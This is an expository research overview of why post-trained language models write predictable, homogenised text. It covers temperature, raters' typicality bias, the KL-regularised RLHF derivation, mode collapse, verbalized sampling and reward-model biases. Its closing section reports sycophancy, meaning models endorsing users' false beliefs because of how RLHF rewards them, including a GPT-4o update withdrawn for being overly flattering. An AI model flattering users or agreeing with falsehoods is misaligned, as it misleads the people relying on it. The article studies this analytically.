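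At the other extreme, text sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities was more surprising than human text, and much of it made no sense. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens available at each step. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up too often. Many of the errors that a low temperature removes therefore come from the model rather than from human writers. GPT-2 needed a temperature a little below 1 to be about as predictable as human text.

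Another remedy is to cut off the unlikely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. This brought GPT-2 close to human text on both measures. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that the remaining tokens are all possible continuations in real language. But like a low temperature, a threshold can also exclude a rare word that a good writer would choose.

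Highly probable text is dull for a simple statistical reason, which Ahmed and Singh illustrate with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 tosses is 20 heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. More than half the time, there are 13, 14 or 15 heads. In the example with the right word, which uses the same numbers, 20 heads is just what an editor wants. But if heads stands for the most expected word, 20 heads is a passage without a single unexpected word, which people hardly ever write. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious because they are trying to tell each other something.

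Readers' ratings follow a similar pattern. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses to which a model had assigned different probabilities. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) found that highly rated texts tend to be about as predictable as human language is on average, although they call their evidence preliminary. So making an erratic text more predictable can improve it, but making it too predictable can harm it. A model whose writing readers prefer to human work presumably has to stop before its text becomes dull.

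### What has changed since GPT-2

Researchers still disagree about why models loop. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes one group of explanations based on repetition in the training text and another based on copying mechanisms that the network develops. Ordinary assistants now loop much less, but the problem has returned in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested such models on problems from a mathematics contest. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its answers, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37%.

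They argue that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping. In one case, a small model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model it learned from looped in only 4%. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the small model can't tell which of ten possible steps is correct, it gives each of them 7%. Restating the fact is now the most probable choice, so at a temperature of zero the model restates it, perhaps again and again. The plain ending was likewise the most probable choice because the alternatives split the rest. Here, though, the larger model clearly favoured the correct step, and the small model lost that preference because it couldn't tell different situations apart. A model that learns poorly may therefore fall back on safe, familiar moves more often than the writers it learned from.

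Temperature also has less effect on current assistants. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted how many tokens various cut-off rules kept at each step in stories by ten such models. At a temperature of 1, top-p sampling kept a median of two, and several newer rules kept one. When only one token is left, temperature has no effect. Many tokens are easy to predict in any text, such as the second half of a long word, so these counts alone don't prove that the models have lost variety.

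The stories are better evidence. Thennal and Hatzel collected stories by amateur writers on Reddit and had four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write from the same prompts at their default settings. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each human story's plot was closer to another human's or to a model's. Among its high-confidence judgments, the model's plot was closer 93% of the time. In a small check with human judges and a different set of models, the figure was 73%. Stories made of common choices would produce this result, because they share something with almost every other story on the prompt, while two unusual stories may share almost nothing. But low temperature is unlikely to be the main reason for these models. When Thennal and Hatzel varied the temperature of their smaller model, its stories stayed alike after preference tuning even at a temperature of 1,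 so much of the narrowing had already happened in training.

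## How raters' taste for familiar text reaches the model

The narrowing during training may start with what raters like. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate answers score familiar text higher than unfamiliar text that is just as correct, which they call typicality bias. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who trained the chess models.) They show mathematically how this bias can lead to mode collapse, in which a model gives the same few responses where many would be acceptable. In their opening example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same pun on "mugged" each time.

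### From a taste to a sharper distribution

The derivation starts by splitting the reward for an answer into two parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × ln p₀(answer)

Here p₀ is the probability the base model gives the whole answer, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Suppose α is 0.5 and two answers are equally useful, but one is twice as probable as the other. The more probable answer then gets 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, more reward.

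RLHF does not maximise this reward alone. If it did, the ideal model would always write the highest-scoring answer, a problem known as distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, which in this derivation is the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities p and the reference probabilities p₀:

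KL = Σ p(answer) × ln [p(answer) / p₀(answer)]

The sum runs over all possible answers and is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference copy gives an answer 50% of the time and the new model always gives it, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The larger β is, the closer training keeps the model to the reference copy, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

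Now suppose training has found the best possible compromise. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total any further, so every answer must bring the same return at the margin. Apart from a constant, that return is the answer's reward minus β × ln(p/p₀). Setting it equal for all answers and solving for p gives

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. There is a neat check on this in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026): any other distribution misses the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from this one.

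The last step is to put the two-part reward into the formula. The raters' taste turns into exp((α/β) × ln p₀), which is just p₀ to the power α/β, so

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, the second factor is the same and cancels, leaving the base model's distribution raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution, so probable answers gain weight and rare ones lose it. The following example uses three equally good answers and sets β to 0.1.

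| | Base model | α = 0.1, so γ = 2 | α = 0.5, so γ = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 50% | 65.8% | 95.2% |
| Second answer | 30% | 23.7% | 4.4% |
| Third answer | 20% | 10.5% | 0.4% |

In the last column, the first answer's reward is only 0.26 higher than the second's. Dividing that by β gives 2.6, and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 13 in the odds.

Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the power 6 is like sampling at a temperature of 1/6, which raises the probabilities of each token to the same power. This sharpening is in the model's weights, so a user who samples at a temperature of 1 still gets the sharpened distribution.

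The 1 in γ comes from the KL penalty, which is the sum of two terms, each with weight β. One rewards variety in the new model's answers, and the other rewards answers to which the reference copy assigns high probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) separates the two terms to control them independently. The second term is a bonus for typical answers, with exactly the same form as the raters' taste, which has weight α. Typicality therefore gets a total weight of α + β and variety a weight of β, and γ is the first weight divided by the second.

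### The evidence that raters have this taste

Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer that was more probable under a base model, on average per token, also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

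Raters clearly lean toward more typical answers, but they often choose the less typical one. When two answers differ in typicality by one standard deviation, raters choose the more typical one about 59% of the time and the less typical one about 41%.

The formula for γ uses the log probability of the whole answer, but the estimate of 0.57 uses the average per token, so it must be converted before it can be used as α. If all the answers are 200 tokens long, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 200 in the total, so α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. With a β of 0.1, γ is then only 1.03, which is hardly any sharpening, whereas the unconverted estimate would give 6.7. With a β of 0.001, γ is 3.9. When lengths differ, one answer can be more typical by the total and another by the average, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer but may raise the average.

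The HelpSteer estimate is also on a scale set by how consistently those raters chose, and a developer's reward model may use a different one. If the developer multiplies all rewards by ten, β must also be ten times as large to leave the result unchanged, so a β from one system can't be combined with an α from another. The reference copy is also usually the model after SFT, so closeness to it is not the same as typicality under the base model. HelpSteer supports a positive α, and thus the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish the size of γ in any actual assistant.

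An appendix to the paper extends the test to four other preference datasets and five smaller base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Chance is 50% and the margin of error is about two points, so most of these results are clearly above chance, but the lowest is not. They are also weaker evidence than the HelpSteer pairs because Zhang, Yu and colleagues could not match the answers for correctness. A base model that has learned some facts will often give a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, and raters prefer right answers whether or not the text is familiar. This might be why the larger base models' probabilities tended to match the raters' choices more often.

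One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4 rather than by people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges gave higher scores to text they found easy to predict, regardless of who wrote it. The UltraFeedback result may therefore reflect GPT-4's preferences more than human taste. It is still relevant to how assistants learn to write, since developers can train on such ratings too.

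### Familiar, clear or merely long

The derivation uses a base model's probability as a measure of how familiar a text is to people. This is only roughly right, because a base model has trained on far more text than any rater has read, including software licences and technical manuals. A stock phrase from a licence may be highly probable and yet strange to most people. The two base models in the HelpSteer test gave similar estimates, so the result is unlikely to depend on the quirks of one model. But their training texts probably overlap a great deal, and neither set of texts matches what the raters had read.

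The formula also assumes that equal increases in log probability raise a rater's score by equal amounts. That can't be true across the whole range, since the most probable continuation of a text is often a repetitive loop, and crowdworkers' ratings in an earlier experiment rose with probability only up to a point. A straight line may fit the ordinary answers in HelpSteer well enough, but training could push a model beyond that range, to where raters no longer prefer more typical text. The formula with a fixed α would then predict too much sharpening.

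Length is another possible confounder. A longer answer may have a higher average log probability because its hard-to-predict opening is a smaller part of it. If raters like longer answers, α would include some of that preference, because the regression on the matched pairs has no separate term for length.

Raters might also be rewarding clarity. If two answers explain a tax rule correctly, one in plain sentences and the other in tangled ones, a base model will probably assign the plain version a higher probability, and a rater who prefers it is hardly biased. Comparing only equally correct answers does not remove this difference. Clarity is part of true usefulness in the formula, so the estimate of α would be smaller in an analysis that accounted for it.

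If clear answers are typical, training will make the output more typical whether raters reward familiarity itself or clarity. But which one they reward affects whether we should regard this as a loss. A better test would use pairs of answers that express the same content equally clearly, one in stock phrases and the other in fresh ones.

Some judges seem to reward less predictable text. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), an analysis of about 8,000 conference papers, reviewers gave slightly higher ratings to papers that were harder for language models to predict. The correlation was tiny, as low as 0.03, and came largely from a few papers with extremely high ratings. But its sign is the opposite of the one in HelpSteer. Reviewers are experts whose job includes looking for new ideas, so their taste may differ from that of people who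 compare everyday answers.

Finally, typicality can enter the reward through pretraining as well as through raters. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and it may keep some of that model's statistics. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models scored single tokens as answers to questions such as what the best thing is. All ten gave higher scores to more frequent words on the "best" prompt, and seven did so even on the "worst" prompt. The paper suggests that this bias comes from pretraining. If so, a reward model could favour common words more than raters do.

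### Whether collapse needs typicality bias

The same formula can produce a narrow output even when α is zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study this case, where there is no typicality term, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. But if several answers get exactly the same reward, they keep the ratios they had in the reference copy, whatever the value of β, so the three answers in the example would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. So with exact ties and perfect training, sharpening requires typicality bias.

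Reward models seldom produce exact ties, though, and a small gap in reward can be enough for the model to strongly favor one answer. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two answers with the same reference probability, a reward gap of 0.1, and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every answer keeps some probability. That probability can be so small that users would almost never see the other answer.

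This kind of collapse can favor either typical or unusual answers. Suppose the reward model scores the 20% answer 0.1 higher than the other two. With a β of 0.1, the shares become 37%, 22% and 40%. With a β of 0.001, the share of that answer, the least typical of the three, rises to nearly 100%. If such gaps were only noise in the reward model, the assistant might end up telling the same odd joke every time, which would be repetitive but not typical. Typicality bias, by contrast, favors familiar text on every prompt. So the account of GX-Chen and colleagues can explain why a slight bias has large effects when β is small, but it doesn't by itself explain why the writing becomes more conventional.

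Disagreement among raters can have a similar effect. *Diverse Preference Learning* proves that RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer a plain ending to an unusual one. A reward model that fits their choices will score the plain ending higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a β of 0.1, this multiplies the odds by 58, so if the two endings were equally likely before training, the unusual one falls to 2%, even though 40% of raters preferred it. This amplification reflects typicality bias when the majority prefers the familiar option, but it favors unusual text when the majority prefers that instead.

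Real training can also drift towards typical answers when the rewards are exactly equal. In one experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, a model with 3 billion weights received a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" and nothing for anything else. Across a range of values for β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer. In most of those runs it was "1", which had been the more likely answer from the start.

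The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which would have kept the original ratio. The steps along the way may explain why the ratio changed. Suppose the model writes "1" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and something wrong otherwise. The average reward is 0.8, and both correct answers beat it by 0.2. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer's logit rises in proportion to this margin times how often the model gives the answer, so "1" gets a push of 0.12 and "2" a push of 0.04. The more common answer moves further ahead because the model gives it more often, and a weak KL penalty does little to restore the balance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. So a model can drift towards typical answers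 without typicality bias, at least in a task this simple.

Textbooks often give another explanation, the direction of the KL divergence, but the shape of the target matters more. Lambert explains that SFT minimises the "forward" form, which tends to spread a model over everything in its target, while reinforcement learning minimises the "reverse" form, which can settle on a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this contrast holds when a model can represent only simple shapes, such as one bell curve. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either form.

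They also propose a remedy, which can be written in the notation of Zhang, Yu and colleagues. It replaces the reward for every answer above a quality threshold with a constant minus β times the answer's log probability under the reference copy. This amounts to setting α to −β, which makes γ zero and all good answers equally likely. With this change, many runs of the number task produced "1" and "2" about equally often. The remedy made less difference on requests from real chat users, where a reward model gave the score. The ordinary methods had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers to these requests (3.9 to 4.0 on average, against 4.0 before training), and the better version of the remedy raised it to 4.6.

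Training on ratings doesn't cause all of the narrowing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT alone made stories less varied, and that the more closely a model fitted its fine-tuning examples, the less varied its output was. But SFT doesn't seem to reduce variety in every case. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) fine-tuned four models on people's survey responses and computer programs, and with enough examples the models' variety moved closer to that of the people. Models apparently pick up whatever variety the SFT examples have. Typicality bias could contribute to narrowing during SFT only indirectly, if the people who write or select the examples prefer conventional ones.

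### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If training has sharpened a model's distribution, the model may still be able to give rare answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues try to elicit them with a prompting method called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each, and may add that every probability should be below 10%. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke produces a particular joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes should produce something like the spread that the base model learned.

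In the paper's examples, three ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced one about a woman named Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

To measure variety, they converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how much the lists differ. The scores below are averages over the models they tested, and a higher score means more variety.

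| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The headline result, a 1.6 to 2.1-fold gain in diversity, comes from comparing the last column with the first. But asking for a list accounts for most of that gain, 59% in stories and 89% in jokes. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling covered about as many of the possible answers as a plain request for all of them, and sometimes fewer. The probabilities may not be used as probabilities either. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), which follows the original implementation, discards them once the model has written them. It also had to specify a length, because otherwise the stories shrank to one sentence.

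Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how much of the base model's variety verbalized sampling recovers, using Tulu, a family of open models with saved versions from each stage of training. After DPO, the version with 70 billion weights kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity on poems when they asked for one poem at a time, and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Much of the loss had already occurred during SFT. The 66.8% figure is for one model and one task. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories in one conversation raised variety in two other model families, but not to the level of the base models. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), resetting some of a model's layers to their pretrained weights added variety on top of verbalized sampling, so the prompt alone had evidently not recovered all the variety available.

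These results show that post-trained models can still produce much of what they seem to have lost, but they are not evidence that typicality bias caused the loss. A model that had narrowed because of reward gaps, or because training reinforced its most common answers more often, might respond to the same prompt in the same way.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that verbalized sampling "improves human evaluation scores by 25.7%". The human raters judged only diversity, so this doesn't show that people liked the less typical texts more, which would be serious evidence against the idea that readers prefer typical writing. The raters saw two texts by the same model, produced with the same method, and rated how similar they were on a four-point scale. The average diversity score for poems rose from 1.90 to 2.39, which matches the 25.7% apart from rounding. The gains were about 12% for stories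 and 64% for jokes.

Quality scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell slightly, from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. *Creative Priming* (2026) found larger drops with two newer models. Its judge gave GPT-5.4 a score of 89.7 for ordinary answers and 85.2 for answers from verbalized sampling, and gave GPT-5-nano 90.6 and 83.2. Readers might agree with these scores, but model judges themselves favor predictable text, and Nik Khah and Bahreini cite evidence that such judges agree poorly with professional writers about creative work.

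## What each stage of post-training changes in the writing

Nik Khah and Bahreini compared stories from each stage of training in two families of open models, with about 7 billion weights per model, to see whether preference tuning makes a model's writing more typical. One family, OLMo-2, includes the base model, the versions after SFT and after DPO, and a final model with extra reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The other family, Zephyr, ends with DPO. Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made", at a temperature of 1. Eleven stories came out empty, leaving 1,389.

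### Predictable to whom

Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each story a surprise score using an unrelated model, the base model of the other family. They also took the story's surprise score under the fully trained model from the writer's own family and subtracted its score under that family's base model. A negative difference means that training made the story more predictable for that family's model.

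| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, unrelated model | OLMo-2, own family | Zephyr, unrelated model | Zephyr, own family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1.915 | +0.434 | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 7.7% lower | −0.581 | | |

When the unrelated model scores the stories, the whole drop occurs at SFT, and the slight rise afterwards is small enough to be noise. But the stories continue to become more predictable through DPO when the family's own trained model scores them. A difference of −0.567 means that, on average, OLMo-2's trained model assigns each token of the DPO stories about 1.8 times the probability its base model does.

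Only the unrelated model's score measures typicality in the sense that the explanation needs. The family's score can fall whenever training teaches a model a new habit, however odd. If DPO taught a model to put a lighthouse in every story, the trained model would find lighthouses familiar, although few human stories have one. The trained model also finds its own stories easy to predict, which exaggerates the drop at the final stage. (OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories avoid this problem, since neither of the two scoring models wrote them, and they still fall from −0.121 to −0.567.)

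Some of the new habits are common to assistants in general. When Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how familiar the same stories were to the other family's trained model, the two models' scores correlated at 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. After they subtracted this shared part, most of the change across stages remained in OLMo-2 and a little under half in Zephyr. DPO therefore seems to have taught each family a partly distinct style. That style was no closer to ordinary human prose than what SFT had already produced.

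This counts against the second premise, that optimising for approval pushes the output further towards the typical. In both families, the writing was as predictable before DPO as after it, so ratings collected for DPO cannot be the main cause of that predictability. The HelpSteer estimate makes this less surprising, since it implied hardly any sharpening for 200-token answers at a β of 0.1. But the test covered only two small models and ten prompts, with stories cut off at 220 tokens, and larger assistants may behave differently.

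### Where the variety goes

A model's stories can become more alike without becoming more predictable word by word. For example, sixteen stories might all be about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter, but each might be worded differently. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this kind of sameness in Olmo 3, a later relative of OLMo-2. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

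| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained without SFT or DPO | | | −7 | 93% |

SFT again causes the largest single loss of variety, but DPO can also cause a substantial one. Instruct had 62% of its variety left when DPO began, and DPO removed 23 points of that, more than a third. In Think, SFT had left so little variety that DPO had hardly any to remove. Preference tuning can therefore make a model's answers more alike even if it doesn't make each one more predictable, and "mode collapse" refers only to the answers becoming more alike.

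The effect of SFT depends on its examples. Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. Instruct started from Think's SFT version and was then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the variety lost in the first. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the broader data, though they note that retraining any collapsed model might restore some variety.

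Instruct's sources included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained on human ratings. Raters' taste may thus have reached Olmo indirectly, through answers it learned to imitate. Comparing stages can't detect this, because the whole effect would appear at the SFT stage. The ratings for a model's own DPO stage may add little typicality while those behind its SFT examples have added a good deal, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

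Some of the variety lost in post-training consisted of errors. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the calculation on correct answers alone. If post-training had only removed mistakes, these would have stayed as varied as before. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained among correct programs, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The figure was 57 to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions, so most of the variety lost on those tasks was among correct answers.

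No such check exists for stories. Variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to about 0.20, and the number of effectively different stories among the sixteen fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although Think's wording became more varied. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred both assistants' less varied stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety on stories and won about half. The base model may have been at a disadvantage, since its developers recommend a temperature of 1 and base models tend to repeat themselves at lower settings.

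### The same models as judges

That 97% is a model's judgment, as are many of the scores that developers use for testing and training. If post-training made model judges prefer predictable text, they would reward the same narrowing that it causes in models' writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having each version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr judge the other family's stories. They showed each judge two stories written for the same prompt, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B". Each judge saw 200 pairs in both orders. The researchers then estimated how the judge's choice depended on the difference in surprise score, with length held constant.

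Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictability. OLMo-2's base model was 5.7 percentage points more likely to pick a story for each point its surprise score was lower, and the final version was 6.9 points more likely. Zephyr's judges slightly favored the less predictable story, by 2.4 points on the same scale at the base stage and 7.6 after DPO. Most pairs differed by much less than a full point in surprise score, so no trained judge moved towards the predictable story by as much as one percentage point in an average pair. With only ten prompts, these estimates are imprecise, but a shift of more than about 3 points in an average pair, or 5 in the pairs whose scores differed most, would be hard to reconcile with the data.

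The design has a weakness that its authors acknowledge. The two stories in a pair always came from different training stages, and models from later stages write more predictably. A judge that liked predictable text but disliked something else about the later stories might appear to have no preference.

Other tendencies changed more. When asked for the better story, Zephyr's base model favoured a story twice as long as its rival by about 5 points, and its DPO version by about 12. OLMo-2's preference for the shorter story grew from about 5 points to about 11. When asked for the more *creative* story, both families shifted towards the longer one. The order of the stories also came to matter more under that question. Swapping them changed OLMo-2's probabilities by 15 points on average before post-training and 37 after, while Zephyr's figure rose from 15 to 21.

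Nik Khah and Bahreini checked the models' competence by pairing each story with a copy whose words were in random order. When asked for the better text, every version chose the intact story at least 88% of the time. When asked for the more creative one, both base models still passed, but every trained version failed, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. It may have taken "creative" to mean "unusual".

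#### Why other studies find a taste for the predictable

Earlier work had given good reason to expect a different result. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. To find out why, the researchers studied open models, whose probabilities they could inspect. Most of these models favoured answers that were easier for them to predict. They did so more strongly than people did, and roughly as much when another model had written the answer. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, so its apparent bias towards its own answers may be a preference for predictable text.

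Taste is probably not the only reason models favor their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether a program would pass a test, which leaves no room for taste. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. It may have made a mistake in writing the program and then missed it when judging.

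*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) is the closest study for fiction. Human raters and an AI judge scored 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models on 11 qualities, without knowing the source. The AI judge gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11 qualities, while the human raters did so only on authenticity and elaboration.

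| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Model judge: human stories | Model judge: AI stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The judge gave less predictable stories lower scores, even for originality and novelty. People also tended to rate these stories lower, but only weakly; the strongest correlation was −0.23, for how effective a story was. For surprise, the judge's ranking of the human stories was almost unrelated to people's ranking.

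These findings are compatible with those of Nik Khah and Bahreini, who asked whether post-training *adds* a taste for predictable text. A judge could have acquired that taste in pretraining, and OLMo-2's base model already tended to prefer such text. The stories differ too, because Tutone and colleagues compared people with assistants, whose writing differs in much besides predictability, such as grammar and polish. Surface style affects automatic scores. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, models' answers scored 1.46 standard deviations above people's for originality, but only 0.80 above after a rewrite to make them sound human, so nearly half of the advantage came from how the models worded their ideas.

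### Length, lists and jargon

Reward models also judge writing, and training can pass their biases on to an assistant's writing. These biases are hard to measure in ordinary answers because a longer answer usually says more. To get around this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o exaggerate one trait of an answer, for example by turning "healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the trait, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Because both texts had been rewritten, any general effect of rewriting should cancel out.

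One study tested preferences for length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, using 100 questions for each trait. Four reward models, three AI assistants and three people per pair chose between two versions of each answer. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1%. Averaged over the five traits, they disagreed with the majority of the human raters in 39.4% of pairs.

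The results varied widely by trait. Reward models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs on lists, because people liked lists too, but in more than half of pairs on jargon and vagueness. Overall, having more of a trait correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and at −0.12 with a person's. Jargon doesn't fit the typicality explanation well, because reward models favored it even though swapping common words for technical ones probably makes a text less predictable.

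Reward models may learn to favor traits that people dislike partly from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, 54.4%. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with expertise, which people value, so a reward model can learn to favor the jargon itself. The researchers then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version lost. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly on vagueness and jargon, but rose slightly on lists and agreement with the user.

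The same thing can happen in DPO, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) showed in *BA-DPO* using a trait unrelated to quality. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour some names. An annotator with the average bias would choose the answer with the favoured name about 73% of the time when two answers were otherwise equal. The model used both kinds of name equally often before DPO, but used the favoured kind 96% of the time afterwards.

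With 227 real annotators, DPO made answers longer. Correcting for the annotators' shared liking for length removed about half of the increase, with no loss in judged quality. But someone has to decide how long the answers should be before making such a correction, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes alone can't determine this. If every annotator leans towards long answers to the same degree, the votes look exactly as they would if long answers were better. The same must be true of typicality, so we can't tell from any number of choices between answers whether raters are biased towards familiar text or familiar text is simply clearer.

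### Agreeable answers

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it endorses what a user believes even when the belief is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula as the argument about typicality to work out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states something false, and before RLHF the model agrees 20% of the time. If β is 0.1 and every agreeing answer gets 0.1 more reward than every correction, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, so the model agrees 40% of the time after training. If the corrections get 0.1 more, agreement falls to 8%. A model that never agreed before RLHF still never agrees in either case.

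RLHF can make a model more or less truthful, depending on whether the reward favors correcting the user's mistakes or agreeing with them. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests something false, and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model draft several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of drafts grew, the kept answers agreed with the mistake more often on these prompts, but less often on the others, which were the majority.

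OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

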